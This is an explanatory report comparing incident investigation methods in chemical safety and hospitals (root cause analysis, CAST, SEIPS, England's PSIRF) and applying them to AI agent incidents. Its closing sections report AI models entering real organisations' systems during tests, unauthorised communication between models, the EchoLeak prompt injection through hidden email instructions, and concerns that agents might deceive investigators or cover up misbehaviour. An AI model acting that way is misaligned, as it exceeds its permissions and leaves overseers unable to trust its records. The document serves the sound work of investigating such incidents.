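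The American arrangement is fast, and it should produce an analysis of every serious event, which neither HSSIB nor Ukom could attempt. The investigators also know the ward and can change its routines the next day. But they work for the hospital, as English investigators did before 2017, and what they learn may never reach another hospital. A team in Ohio that found an implant's label hard to read could warn its own surgeons and complain to the manufacturer, but it could compare the error with cases elsewhere only if other hospitals shared their files. Members of Congress introduced bills in 2022 and 2024 to create a National Patient Safety Board, but neither became law.

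AI companies investigated their own agents' intrusions in 2026 much as American hospitals investigate their own serious events. England's experience suggests that companies should keep doing this, because a national body can investigate only a small share of cases.

| | CSB | HSSIB |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A chemical release that causes death, serious injury or substantial property damage; companies must report within eight hours | A patient safety risk that HSSIB selects using four criteria, or an order from the health secretary |
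| **Unit of study** | Usually one accident, explained in full | Usually a national problem, approached through one or a few cases |
| **Powers** | Enter the site, take samples, inspect records and issue subpoenas that a court can enforce | Enter premises, seize items and compel interviews; obstruction is an offence |
| **Size** | 42 staff and $14.4 million (fiscal 2025) | Fewer than 50 full-time equivalent staff and £5.8 million (2024–25) |
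| **Duration** | 365 to 465 days for the four investigations finished in fiscal 2025 | Varies, with published targets; the mental health reports appeared in 2024–25 after an order in 2023 |
| **Output** | Four completed investigations and 81 short accident summaries in fiscal 2025; recommendations to companies, regulators, trade associations and unions | 16 reports and 20 recommendations in 2025–26; recommendations to national bodies only |

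## What is wrong with root cause analysis?

Root cause analysis is a family of methods that trace an event back through its causes to the ones thought fundamental. Hospitals borrowed it from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Some complaints about it concern the method itself, while others would apply to almost any investigation an organisation carries out on itself. An AI company reviewing its own agents' behaviour should probably worry more about the second kind.

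### The procedure, and a wrong lens

A hospital usually assigns a root cause analysis to a small team of its own staff. The team reads the records, interviews witnesses and draws a timeline. Wherever the timeline departs from what should have happened, the team asks why, and then asks why again about the answer. It arranges the answers in a diagram, with the event at one end and the causes branching away from it. Finally, it writes an action plan listing changes for the hospital to make. A typical analysis takes one to three months, according to *How to perform a root cause analysis for workup and future prevention*.

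*The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) opens with a case from a large hospital. A patient had a routine cataract operation, which replaces the clouded lens of the eye with an artificial one. The surgeon was experienced but put in the wrong lens. Staff noticed soon afterwards, and the patient went back to theatre for the right one.

The hospital's analysis established that the surgeon had brought one lens into the room and an assistant had brought another, which was wrong. The team concluded that the wrong lens ended up in the patient's eye because two lenses were available and the double check had failed. It planned a training programme, better documentation, a poster about double checks, and a new protocol stressing that the surgeon was responsible for selecting the lens.

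A year later, another surgeon at the same hospital put the wrong lens into a different patient, and this time the surgeon had picked the lens.

In effect, the hospital had responded to an assistant's mistake by telling surgeons to choose the lens, and then a surgeon made the same mistake. Nothing in the plan, as Peerally and colleagues summarise it, kept a second lens out of the room or made a wrong one harder to pick up. The team could have asked why two people had each fetched a lens for one patient, whether the boxes looked alike, and how often the double check failed when nobody was harmed. HSIB asked similar questions about the wrong hip parts, and its answers concerned labels and barcode scanners.

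### Eight problems

Peerally and colleagues list eight problems with how hospitals use root cause analysis, starting with its name. "Root cause" suggests that an accident has one cause, or very few, so teams look for a simple chain of events. Timelines encourage this. If staff had been fetching spare lenses for years, the habit would have no obvious place on a timeline of one morning.

The quality of the work is also doubtful. The team has to reconstruct events from records, rotas and interviews, some of which are unreliable. In other high-risk industries, professional accident investigators do this, but in hospitals local staff usually do it, and they may have no training in interviewing or in human factors, the study of how equipment and working conditions affect what people do.

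Root cause analysis is also open to what the paper calls "political hijack". The team has a deadline, so finishing the report can become the goal. Its members must also keep working with the people they are investigating, so they may stop at a cause that suits everyone. *Root Cause Analysis Gone Wrong* (Peerally and Dixon-Woods, 2018) discusses a kidney transplant in which the anaesthetist gave 30,000 units of heparin, a drug that prevents clotting, instead of 3,000. The patient survived but lost the new kidney. The transplant surgeon, who was influential at the hospital, complained angrily about incompetence. The patient safety officer tried to examine how the error could happen, but the staff involved seemed to have already made up their minds. The hospital dismissed the anaesthetist, and the analysis led to no other change.

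The fourth problem is weak remedies. Teams tend to settle for reminders and training, partly because few of their members know how to design anything better, and a badly designed remedy can create a new risk elsewhere. Hospitals also implement only 45% to 70% of the planned actions, according to estimates cited by Peerally and colleagues. Patient Safety Solutions' *Forget Brexit* (2016) reports figures at the low end of that range for American veterans' hospitals, which had not implemented 30% of actions and had only partly implemented another 25%.

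Staff who report an incident often never hear what came of it, which gives them less reason to report the next one. *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From*, a review of practice in the English NHS, cites a survey in which only 28% of the staff who had reported an incident had received feedback on what was done about it, and 60% had seen similar incidents happen again.

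A sixth problem is that each analysis covers one incident in one organisation. A single wrong lens looks like a slip, even if the same mistake has happened in fifty hospitals and the packaging might be to blame. Someone would have to compare the fifty files to see the pattern. A hospital that looks at incidents one at a time may also spend money preventing a freak event.

Hospitals are also confused about blame. They tell staff that the analysis isn't about blame, while employers, professional regulators and courts still assign it, sometimes for the same event. Peerally and colleagues accept that some conduct is unacceptable and shouldn't be excused. But they are wary of the decision charts that some hospitals use to sort acceptable acts from unacceptable ones, because a yes-or-no answer leaves out the messy conditions in which people were working.

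The last of the eight is the "problem of many hands". Many organisations contribute to a harm, and none is responsible for all of it or able to put it right. A hospital cannot redesign a supplier's equipment, so its analysts tend to redefine the problem as one the hospital can address, for example by reminding staff to be careful. The AI test intrusions of 2026 look similar, since the contractor and each developer could have changed only their own part of the arrangements.

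Even so, Peerally and colleagues call root cause analysis promising and want hospitals to do it better.

### Asking why five times

Card (2016) argues in *The problem with '5 whys'* that hospitals should abandon the "5 whys", a popular version of root cause analysis that comes from Toyota. The team asks why something happened, then asks why about each answer until it has asked five times. It treats the fifth answer as the root cause and tries to fix that.

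Card tries this on a case in which a patient receives medicine meant for someone else. One team might find that nobody checked the patient's wristband because it was missing. The ward's wristband printer had broken down when a label jammed, and the label jammed because the printer was badly designed. That team would recommend a better printer. Another team could begin with the fact that two patients with similar names were in the same room. The ward could not move them because it had too few nurses. Some nurses had caught norovirus, which had spread because staff skipped time-consuming precautions, and they skipped them because the culture there was to get the job done. That team would leave the printer alone and try to change the culture.

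Both chains are reasonable explanations of the same mistake. Card's full diagram of the case has 30 causal pathways and more than 75 causes and contributing factors, so a team that picks one root cause covers less than 3% of what it could act on.

The stopping point is just as arbitrary. If the team skips the question about the jammed label, it has one "why" left and can go on to ask how the hospital buys its equipment. The root cause then depends on how far back each answer goes. There is also no reason to think that the most distant cause is the best one to fix. If nurses could not give a medicine without first checking the wristband, the state of the printer would hardly matter for preventing this error.

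Trainers like to illustrate the technique with a story about a monument in Washington, but Card reports that much of it is wrong. In the story, harsh cleaning chemicals were damaging the stone. The chemicals were needed to remove pigeon droppings, the pigeons came for the spiders, the spiders came for the midges, and the midges came for the lights. The solution was to turn on the lights an hour later. According to Card, the monument was the Lincoln Memorial, pigeons were not an issue, and the water used in cleaning caused the damage. Turning on the lights later did cut the number of midges by about 85%. But nobody had asked what the lights were for, and they went back on after tourists who had driven hundreds of miles to take photographs complained every day.

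Card argues from examples and doesn't measure what teams using the technique achieve. A diagram of 75 causes is also hard to act on, because no hospital can deal with all of them and the diagram doesn't rank them. Still, the examples show that two competent teams can use the technique properly and reach unrelated conclusions. That inconsistency is unacceptable in an investigation whose findings other companies are supposed to act on.

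### What the analyses produce

The best-known figures come from Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Our current approach to root cause analysis*. They reviewed all 302 root cause analyses that a 750-bed teaching hospital in New York State carried out between 2001 and 2008, and sorted the proposed remedies by type. Only 106 of the analyses proposed any remedies. Teams proposed none when they decided that staff had met the standard of care and that no action was needed.

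Those 106 analyses contained 499 remedies. (The paper's abstract gives 731, but its percentages fit 499.) Training was the most common, at 20%, followed by changes to a process, such as a new clinical protocol, at 19.6%. Another 15.2% were "policy reinforcement", which meant reminding staff of an existing rule. Changes to the physical environment and changes to computer systems each made up less than 5%, according to Kellogg and colleagues. In one case, a surgical team had left a sponge inside a patient. The analysts concluded that the hospital's policy for counting sponges was effective as written and that human error was a factor. They proposed re-emphasising the policy at staff meetings.

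Over the eight years, the hospital analysed 25 cases in which something had been left inside a patient, and such cases continued to occur. Kellogg and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the remedies. They may be right, but they cannot establish it from their data. The hospital performed about 35,000 operations a year, so there was roughly one case in every 11,000 operations. At that rate, even a real improvement would be hard to detect. Nobody knows how many cases there would have been without the analyses. The figures for types of remedy are more reliable, although they describe one hospital a long time ago.

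Newer evidence from Australia makes it harder to dismiss the findings from that hospital as old or unusual. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* (Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues, 2025) examined 300 investigations of the most serious incidents at 56 health services, nearly all from 2022 and 2023. The most common method was root cause analysis or a revised version of it, used in 39% of the investigations. The researchers sorted the contributing factors by where in the health system they lay, and 47% concerned people, such as a clinician's decision or communication within a team. In 32 investigations, these were the only factors identified. Investigators identified no contributing factors in 23% of the investigations. The researchers rated just 6% of the recommendations as strong, meaning likely to work and to last without depending on staff to behave differently.

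Almost all of these investigators wrote that they had taken a systems approach, and they presumably meant it. But they often relied on interviews and documents, where the easiest thing to find is a person who didn't follow a procedure. Investigators have to observe the work on a normal day to learn whether anybody follows that procedure.

It is still unclear whether root cause analysis reduces harm. A review by Bowditch and colleagues found little evidence that any method of investigating health care incidents does. Kellogg and colleagues knew of no trials of root cause analysis or of the remedies it produces. The method may work better than its critics think, but after nearly three decades of compulsory use in American hospitals, its supporters should have firmer evidence that it works.

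### The same complaint in industry

Safety engineers outside health care have made similar criticisms. Nancy Leveson, who studies accidents in complex systems at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has called the "5 whys" perhaps the most simplistic accident analysis technique, in a passage Card quotes. *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare teaching slides on Leveson's method, warns of "root cause seduction". Believing in a root cause gives people an illusion of control. They fix a symptom but not the process that produced it, and they keep having the same accident.

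Slides published by SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, credit the phrase to John Carroll and add that if an accident is a chain of five events, any of the five could be called the root cause, so the choice is arbitrary. More importantly, some causes aren't events, so they never appear in the chain. At Texas City, BP's cost-cutting target was in force from the filling of the tower to the explosion. An investigator who only asks what happened just before each event could easily miss it.

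A causal chain has no natural end, either. BP's investigators went back as far as the refinery's poor safety culture, and the CSB went on to the decisions of senior executives and the regulator. Nothing about the explosion determines which of them stopped in the right place. Investigators tend to stop at a cause they can do something about and are allowed to mention. A bulletin from IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, describes part of the problem as "What You Look For Is What You Find", because the causes investigators look for depend on their model of accidents. Chemical Processing's *Get To The Root Of Accidents* points out that organisational politics can then keep some of the causes they find out of the report.

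Hindsight bias makes all this worse. People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how foreseeable it was. Once the wrong lens is in the patient's eye, a second lens in the room looks like an obvious warning. It might not have looked like one that morning if spare lenses were often there and nothing had ever gone wrong. The investigator then concludes that staff should have noticed, and recommends that they be more careful. Investigators can guard against this by finding out how often the same conditions occurred without an accident. For an AI incident, that would mean looking at the many test runs in which the same weak isolation did no harm, as well as the one in which it did.

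The CSB still uses the term, but in the plural, and it directs its investigators towards a company's management from the start, which is very different from asking five whys. Some people in health care have proposed renaming the method "systems analysis", according to PSNet's *Root Cause Analysis*. The CSB's example suggests that the name matters less than where investigators are expected to look.

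### How good is the defence?

Defenders of the method accept most of these criticisms but say that they describe bad root cause analysis. Patient Safety Solutions, an American consultancy, answered Peerally and colleagues point by point within weeks and agreed with nearly all of it, but still called root cause analysis probably the most important learning tool for an organisation with a good safety culture. It also objected that hospitals have far too many incidents, especially if near misses count, for a national team to travel to each one. It added that a wrong-lens error had prompted its own people, more than 20 years earlier, to develop one of the first surgical "timeout" protocols, which became a model for state and national ones.

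At least one larger case is encouraging. To reduce bloodstream infections with MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics, the United Kingdom required a root cause analysis of every case caught in health care. *Preventing healthcare-associated MRSA bacteremia* describes this as a cornerstone of a successful campaign. The analyses were only one part of that campaign, so its success can't be attributed to them alone. The method may also suit infections unusually well, because hospitals can count them reliably and already know a lot about how they spread. More generally, *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* concludes that the method's past results are mixed, but that improvement is possible if an organisation chooses the exact process carefully and runs it well.

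*RCA2: Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm* (2015), published by the National Patient Safety Foundation, an American non-profit, is the most detailed attempt to define good root cause analysis. RCA2 stands for "root cause analysis and action". The foundation calls the old term "problematic" because it implies a single cause, but kept most of it to avoid confusing hospitals. The report tells teams to look for several contributing factors and not to accept human error as a root cause, because if a well-trained person made a mistake under normal working conditions, someone else can make it too.

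RCA2 also recommends how to organise a review. It should start within 72 hours. People involved in the event should give evidence but not sit on the team, and team members should get time for the review during working hours. One named person, never a committee, is responsible for carrying out each action, and the hospital must measure whether it was done or whether it worked. If managers reject an action, they should record why and tell the team. Staff and patients should hear the findings. Hospitals should choose what to investigate by risk as well as by harm, because near misses are 10 to 300 times as common as the accidents they foreshadow. They can review similar events as a group.

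These rules address much of what Peerally and colleagues say about the name, weak remedies and poor feedback, and some of what they say about isolated incidents. They might not have prevented the second wrong lens, though. RCA2 classes double checks, new procedures and training as weak remedies, and these made up most of that hospital's plan. But it calls for only one remedy of at least intermediate strength per review, and it counts "enhanced documentation" as intermediate. The plan included better documentation, so it might have passed.

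Research has not yet shown that better guidance produces better remedies. Strong recommendations were still rare in the Australian investigations, which date from seven or more years after RCA2 appeared, although Bowditch and colleagues did not compare RCA2 with older versions. A small English study casts doubt on whether dropping root cause analysis would be enough to improve remedies. In *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking*, Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues (2026) compared seven root cause analyses at a mental health trust with seven investigations done after the trust had switched to a systems-based method. The newer investigations involved families much more and scored better on taking a systems approach. Yet 89% of their remedies were of the weakest type, such as reminders and revised policies, compared with 82% before. The difference between the two percentages means little,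 because the study covered only 14 reports from one trust and the newer cases included more deaths. But there was no sign of the large improvement one would expect if the old method had been the main obstacle.

The defenders are right that much of the trouble lies in execution, and an AI company could adopt most of the RCA2 rules for its own reviews now. But an organization cannot give its own investigators independence from its management or authority over other organizations. Under RCA2, the hospital appoints the team, and its chief executive decides which actions to accept, including any that would reverse the chief executive's own decisions. The guidance encourages hospitals to share what they learn but cannot require it. Even a perfectly run team investigating the first wrong lens would have had no power to see another hospital's files or make a manufacturer change its packaging.

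## Which methods have replaced root cause analysis?

AcciMap, SEIPS and CAST are among the best-known alternatives to root cause analysis. All three are forms of systems analysis, which is used to study how the parts of an organisation and its surroundings combine to allow an accident. An investigator with good evidence can try any of them on a large sheet of paper, though doing them well takes practice. Hospitals across England must now follow a framework that favours systems methods.

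### AcciMap

In the 1990s, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen introduced AcciMap, a chart with horizontal bands. The lowest band is for equipment and physical surroundings, and the next is for what people on the spot did. Above these are bands for local managers, the company's leadership, regulators and finally government.

The analyst writes the accident near the bottom of the chart, puts each contributing factor in the band of whoever controlled it, and draws arrows from each factor to the ones it influenced. Every arrow is a claim about cause, so it needs evidence. The analyst should also drop any factor that made no difference to the outcome. Once the chart is finished, the analyst asks who in each band could change something.

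In a diagram of the Texas City refinery explosion, the false level gauge would go in the bottom band, and the three hours of filling without draining would go in the one above. Staffing at the control board would go in the local managers' band, and the 25% cost-cutting target in the band for BP's leadership. The regulators' band would include the citation that OSHA issued over a similar vent stack and then withdrew. An arrow from the cost target to the staffing would need proof, such as a memo showing that managers had cut posts to meet the target.

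AcciMap gives the analyst little help in finding the factors. The bands are the main prompt, because a regulators' band that is still empty may mean that nobody has asked about the regulators.

### SEIPS

SEIPS, the Systems Engineering Initiative for Patient Safety, offers a fuller list of places to look by dividing a workplace into six elements: the people, their tasks, their tools and technology, the organisation, the internal environment (such as lighting and layout) and the external environment (such as regulation and funding). Together these shape how people do the work, which in turn affects the outcome. NHS England's *SEIPS quick reference guide and work system explorer* (2022) puts people at the centre of its diagram, on the principle that design should support them.

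Investigators go through the elements and list what helped and what got in the way. They then look for interactions between the factors, which is harder. On the *Systems Engineering Initiative for Patient Safety (SEIPS) worksheet* from New Zealand's Health Quality & Safety Commission, they give each factor one to five plus or minus signs, depending on how strongly it helped or hindered. In one example, a bathroom's leaky tap gets one minus and its dim lighting gets three. Their interaction also gets three, presumably because a wet floor is more dangerous when nobody can see it. An investigator who only listed the tap under "tools" and the lighting under "environment" would miss that interaction.

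### CAST

Nancy Leveson's method, CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), treats an accident as a failure of control. Someone or something was meant to keep a hazard within limits, and the investigator asks why that did not work. Controlling a hazard requires accurate information about it. At Texas City, a gauge gave the operators a false reading, so some of their actions may have made sense given what they believed about the tower.

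Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, sets out nine steps:

1. Identify the system and the hazard involved in the loss.
2. State the safety constraint, meaning the condition that must hold to keep the hazard from doing harm.
3. Draw the control structure. This shows everyone and everything meant to enforce the constraint, with their responsibilities, their means of control and the information they receive.
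4. Establish the events that led directly to the loss.
5. Analyse the physical level, including which equipment or barriers failed and why.
6. Move up the control structure one level at a time. For each controller, ask what they knew, what they wrongly believed, what pressures they were under and why their control failed.
7. Examine communication and coordination across the whole structure.
8. Find out what had changed over time, and whether the controls had weakened.
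9. Write the recommendations.

The investigator can keep adding to the control structure during the later steps. Step 6 differs most from an ordinary hospital review, because the investigator has to explain why a nurse's action seemed reasonable at the time, not just write that the nurse should have noticed something. According to the MIT OpenCourseWare slides on CAST, almost every accident involves both an operator's "error" and a flawed management decision, so finding the error is not a reason to end the investigation.

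### The wrong lens again

The hospital that put the wrong lens into a patient's eye blamed the error on the presence of two lenses and a failed double check. Reanalyzing the case with CAST produces more questions than findings because the published account is short, but those questions lead to remedies missing from the hospital's plan.

The hazard is a lens of the wrong power within the surgeon's reach during the operation. The safety constraint could be that only the lens chosen for this patient enters the theatre, but the hospital's plan contained no such rule.

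The control structure includes the surgeon, the assistant and whoever did the double check. Theatre managers decide where to keep lenses and who fetches them. Further up, the manufacturer designs the box, and national bodies set standards for labels and checks.

The surgeon and the assistant each fetched a lens. The assistant may not have known about the surgeon's lens, or staff may usually have brought a spare. Either way, nothing stopped two people from doing the same job. This coordination failure came before the double check, and the obvious remedy is to give the job to one named person.

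The investigator would then ask what the staff had compared the lens with during the double check. Reading the label aloud proves little if the patient's measurements are in another room. The investigator would also watch ordinary operations and find out how often the check caught a wrong lens. If nobody had ever counted, the managers could not have known whether the check worked.

The hospital's new protocol made the surgeon responsible for selecting the lens but apparently gave them no better information. A CAST analysis might not have prevented the second wrong lens, but at step 6 the investigator would have had to ask what could mislead a surgeon who was trying to choose correctly.

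### Ranking the remedies

A good analysis can still lead to a weak remedy, such as a poster. To catch this, investigators can use the action hierarchy, which grades each proposed remedy by how much it depends on people remembering to do the right thing. The American RCA2 guidance uses a version with three grades.

| Grade | How the remedy works | Hospital example | For the wrong lens |
|---|---|---|---|
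| **Strong** | Removes the hazard or makes the mistake physically impossible | Tubes with fittings that connect only to the right machine | A cabinet outside the theatre that releases only the lens matching the patient's record |
| **Intermediate** | Makes the mistake less likely, but still relies partly on people | Keeping drugs with similar packaging on separate shelves | A barcode scanner that warns staff of a mismatch |
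| **Weak** | Relies on people to remember or take care | Retraining staff, or reminding them of a policy | The poster and the training programme that the hospital chose |

The preference for strong remedies comes from engineering. A fitting that cannot connect to the wrong machine still works at four in the morning with a new nurse on duty, whereas staff forget their training or leave. But a strong remedy can create a new danger. A surgeon may need a different lens if the eye tears during the operation, so a locked lens cabinet would need an emergency release. Weak remedies such as training are also useful, for instance when nobody has ever shown the staff how to use a machine.

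Grading remedies requires judgement. In their 2026 comparison of 14 reports, Challinor and colleagues used a similar ranking from workplace safety. They gave a red-amber-green tool for escalating risks the middle grade, although it helps only if staff use it. Only three of the roughly 190 remedies in those reports earned the top grade, including a change of policy and premises to stop staff using personal phones at work. Challinor and colleagues add that the ranking suits stable hazards and standard procedures better than mental health care, where the danger may depend on a patient's changing state of mind.

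### England's new framework

Under England's old Serious Incident Framework, hospitals had to investigate every incident above a threshold of seriousness. The definition of a serious incident ran to almost two pages, according to *Closing investigations*, a 2025 study of the policy. For serious, complex cases, hospitals had 60 working days to complete a comprehensive report. They spent much of their effort meeting these requirements, even when an incident closely resembled one they had already investigated.

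NHS England's *Patient Safety Incident Response Framework* (PSIRF) abolished the "serious incident" category and the threshold for it. It was published in August 2022 and, according to *The Patient Safety Incident Response 5 Years On* (Couto and Welch, 2026), became mandatory for NHS trusts in autumn 2023. Each organisation now studies its own incidents, complaints and data on inequalities, then publishes a plan stating which kinds of event it will examine over the next 12 to 18 months and how. The integrated care board, the local NHS body that plans and pays for care, has to agree to the plan.

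A hospital must still investigate any death that was more likely than not due to problems in care. For most other events it can choose a lighter method from NHS England's *Guide to responding proportionately to patient safety incidents* (2022). In a "swarm huddle", staff gather at the scene as soon as possible to work out what happened and what to change. In an "after action review", a facilitator asks the people involved what they expected to happen, what did happen, how the two differed and what they can learn. A team review suits older incidents, which staff may no longer remember clearly. The guide also recommends that hospitals observe everyday work.

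A hospital may decide only to record an incident and talk to the people affected. The guide allows this if the hospital already understands the risk, or is working on the known causes, and is checking whether its remedies work. Since the September 2025 edition, even a "never event", such as implanting the wrong lens, no longer requires a full investigation. A hospital with several lens mix-ups could study them together and use the time saved to change how it stores lenses.

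A hospital that is free to choose which incidents to investigate could leave out the ones that would embarrass it most. The charity Patient Safety Learning has recommended collecting hospitals' published plans centrally and has asked the government to consider independent reviews of them. Hospital staff also find it hard to explain to a family why nobody is investigating their case.

Other industries are also moving towards selective investigation. The Energy Institute's *Reporting, investigating and learning from incidents, accidents and events* (2026) reports that international regulators want energy companies to decide which incidents and near misses deserve investigation, and to consider organisational factors when they investigate.

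### What happened when hospitals switched

The early evidence is mostly about how staff use the new methods, not whether patients are safer. *Understanding adverse incident responses in mental health care* (Challinor, Berzins and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 19 professionals at two mental health trusts between June 2023 and September 2024. All thought the systems approach was more robust, and none preferred root cause analysis. But both trusts had only recently switched, and the sample included no frontline clinicians without leadership duties.

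HSSIB's *Investigating under the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF)* (2025) draws on interviews with 18 of HSSIB's own investigators and teachers about what they had seen and heard from hospital staff. They said nearly everyone in patient safety now knew the name SEIPS, but many used it superficially. Beginners sorted factors into the six elements, which one interviewee called "buckets", without examining how they interacted. By July 2025, 21,952 NHS staff had enrolled on HSSIB's introductory course, but only 6,598 had completed it. Because the interviewees were volunteers describing other people's work, their account is weak evidence of how common the problem is. It is still plausible, because sorting factors under six headings is much easier than working out how they interact.

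Lack of time makes it harder to investigate well. Some hospitals still collect written statements because interviews take too long to arrange, and some staff train and investigate in their own time. The new framework addresses this by having hospitals investigate less often. The mental health trust studied in 2026 completed 28 of the more thorough investigations in the last year of the old framework and seven in a year under the new one. Hospitals now use after action reviews for many of the incidents they would once have investigated, so the quality of those reviews matters a great deal, but there is little sign that anyone checks it. In *Psychosocial supports for staff in maternity hospitals and units following adverse events* (2026), an Irish survey, seven units described their after action reviews. Five had not evaluated them, and another had only verbal feedback.

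Two analysts may also reach different conclusions about the same event. A fair test would give several teams identical evidence and compare their findings. A rougher comparison comes from HSSIB, which reinvestigated an incident that a hospital had already examined. The hospital had looked at one part of the patient's journey, and HSSIB's investigators thought the hospital's proposed changes would only add "safety clutter", meaning safety work that makes nobody safer. But HSSIB was judging its own work against the hospital's, and it had more expertise and a wider remit, so the difference may have had little to do with method. Root cause analysis can also produce different conclusions about the same event, as Card's two explanations of one medication error showed. An AcciMap or a CAST control structure at least makes it easier for a reviewer to see what the analyst did not examine.

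Systems analysis can also make it harder to hold anyone responsible. In the interviews at the two trusts, some people worried about "missing the bad apple", and one doubted that investigators were picking up poor practice robustly enough. Others said that blame had moved from frontline staff to middle managers. Under PSIRF, questions of misconduct are kept separate and referred to the employer, a professional regulator or the police. That seems right, and CAST still requires the investigator to record exactly what each person did. But misconduct is referred only if somebody recognises it, so investigators need clear rules about when to refer.

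Nobody has shown that the new methods reduce harm, which is the hardest objection to answer. In the comparison of 14 reports, the newer investigations scored an average of 1.73 out of 2 for quality, against 1.09 for the root cause analyses. But the scoring tool favoured the newer ones because it was designed for systems-based reports. The newer reports also contained about 19 remedies each, compared with eight in the root cause analyses. That is a lot for a trust to carry out, and the most common type was a reminder to follow an existing policy or standard. The Response Study, a national evaluation that was due to run until May 2026, examines how PSIRF works across the NHS and whether its flexibility is fair to patients, but its website gives no results.

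Some of the trouble probably has little to do with the choice of method. *Root cause analysis in the NHS* (Kumar, Kline and Boylin, 2020) proposed keeping root cause analysis but taking it away from the people who manage the service under investigation, arguing that they have an interest in the result. Some hospital staff interviewed by HSSIB described the same pressure under the new framework, saying they had to write reports that their organisation would accept and that covered only internal problems it could fix quickly. The framework also expects investigations across several organisations, but these rarely happened because they were too difficult to coordinate.

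## What would an investigator of an AI incident need to see and test?

Investigators can often rerun an AI incident, whereas chemical investigators cannot fill the Texas City tower a second time, and no hospital would repeat a wrong-lens operation to find out how often the double check fails. If the developer has kept the right model and records, AI incident investigators can run the same task hundreds of times, changing one condition each time. But nearly all the evidence is on computers that belong to the developer or its contractors, and some of it may last only weeks.

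### What can go wrong with an agent

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the possible causes of an agent's failure into three groups. System factors come from development and include the training data, the training method, the developer's standing instructions to the model (the system prompt) and the code that passes messages between the model, its user and its tools (the scaffolding). Contextual factors come from the particular task, such as an unclear request, a tool with too many permissions or a web page containing hostile instructions. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent handled the task. It may have overlooked or misread something, made a poor choice or carried out a sensible choice incorrectly. "Cognitive" here describes only what an agent visibly did, and the paper does not assume that agents think like people.

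One of the paper's cases is EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let an email with hidden instructions make the assistant reveal private information. The scaffolding had failed to filter the message (a system factor), and an attacker could put the message in an inbox that the assistant read (a contextual factor). The cognitive error is harder to identify. The model may have mistaken the hidden text for a request from its user, or it may have recognised it as hostile and complied anyway. Those errors probably need different remedies, and outsiders cannot tell which occurred without the logs.

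Ezell and colleagues' framework has no separate group for organisational influences, which hospital and chemical investigators would examine most closely. An aviation scheme described in the paper has a whole level for them. An investigator could fill in all three of the framework's groups without asking who had approved the test. Sidhu and colleagues help fill this gap because they want companies to preserve organisational records too, including the risks that managers accepted, the safeguards they documented and the routes for approving decisions or escalating a concern.

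### The evidence

| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Transcripts** | What the agent received, wrote and did, in order | One transcript does not show how often the behaviour occurs |
| **Activity logs** | What the scaffolding passed on, altered or blocked, and when | The developer may delete them within weeks |
| **System documentation** | How the developer designed the system and what it had recently changed | The system may not have worked as designed |
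| **Tool records** | What the agent could reach, and what happened there | Another company may hold them |
| **The exact model version and settings** | Whether the behaviour recurs, and under what conditions | The developer may have replaced the model |
| **Training data and environments** (the simulated tasks on which a model practises) | Whether training contained or rewarded similar behaviour | There is far too much for people to read |
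| **Staff interviews** | Who knew what, who decided, and why | Witnesses forget, or fear the consequences of speaking |

Ezell and colleagues match each kind of evidence to the causes it can reveal. System documentation helps identify only system factors, and information about tools helps identify only contextual factors. The agent's reasoning and actions, and access to the model itself, help identify all three groups of causes.

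An agent's own records may be unreliable. A model's written reasoning does not always match what drove its actions, and METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, warned in October 2026 that AI systems could cover up misbehaviour. Investigators should therefore compare transcripts with records the agent could not have altered, such as network logs kept on a separate machine.

Investigators also need to know how the company chose the transcripts it handed over. In September 2026, Anthropic published its own assessment of four incidents in which its models had entered real organisations' systems during tests. Its first search, through about 141,000 transcripts, found three. The fourth was in a set the search had missed, and staff noticed that set only while assembling files for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

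Some evidence is too sensitive to publish. Ezell and colleagues propose that an incident report contain redacted logs, the exact versions of the model and its tools, and settings such as those that control randomness. The developer would keep the complete logs and a record of each tool's state before, during and after the event (the contents of a shopping basket, for instance), and show them to investigators on request. For severe enough incidents, investigators could also examine the scaffolding code and the model's internals, perhaps at the developer's premises.

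Working on site would limit the risk of theft. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had earlier that year stolen one of its keys for using public models, though it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive. The theft of a copy of an unreleased model would be much worse.

Keeping logs for longer helps investigators, but it also leaves more private conversations for someone to misuse. When Ezell and colleagues wrote their paper, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some approved customers the option of having nothing stored. The paper suggests that developers compromise by keeping logs for longer when an agent does riskier work, such as making purchases from a user's account.

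An investigator would need to interview staff as well as read logs. In a letter to Anthropic, Representative Greg Casar noted that an OpenAI team had observed unauthorised communication by the company's models in late May 2026, but that nobody had escalated its significance. He asked whether anyone at Anthropic or its contractor Irregular had also noticed anything odd, such as unexpected network traffic, before 23 July. A network log could show that the traffic existed, but the investigator would have to ask engineers whether they saw it and decided it was somebody else's problem.

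### METR's proposal

On 28 July 2026, METR published a plan called *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. Propensities are what a model tends to do, rather than what it can do, and misalignment is behaviour that conflicts with what its developers or users intended. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log misalignment incidents systematically. Independent researchers would investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation in depth.

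Some of METR's questions are about the agent's behaviour: which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards, how the agent's reasoning developed, whether it tried to deceive people, and whether copies of the model cooperated. Complete transcripts could answer much of this. METR also wants to know whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. Transcripts don't record that, so researchers would have to run the models in similar situations.

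METR's other questions are whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably address its causes. To answer these, researchers would use a model to search the training data and count similar episodes. They would also interview staff and, for the most thorough investigations, ask the developer to run experiments with part of the training data removed.

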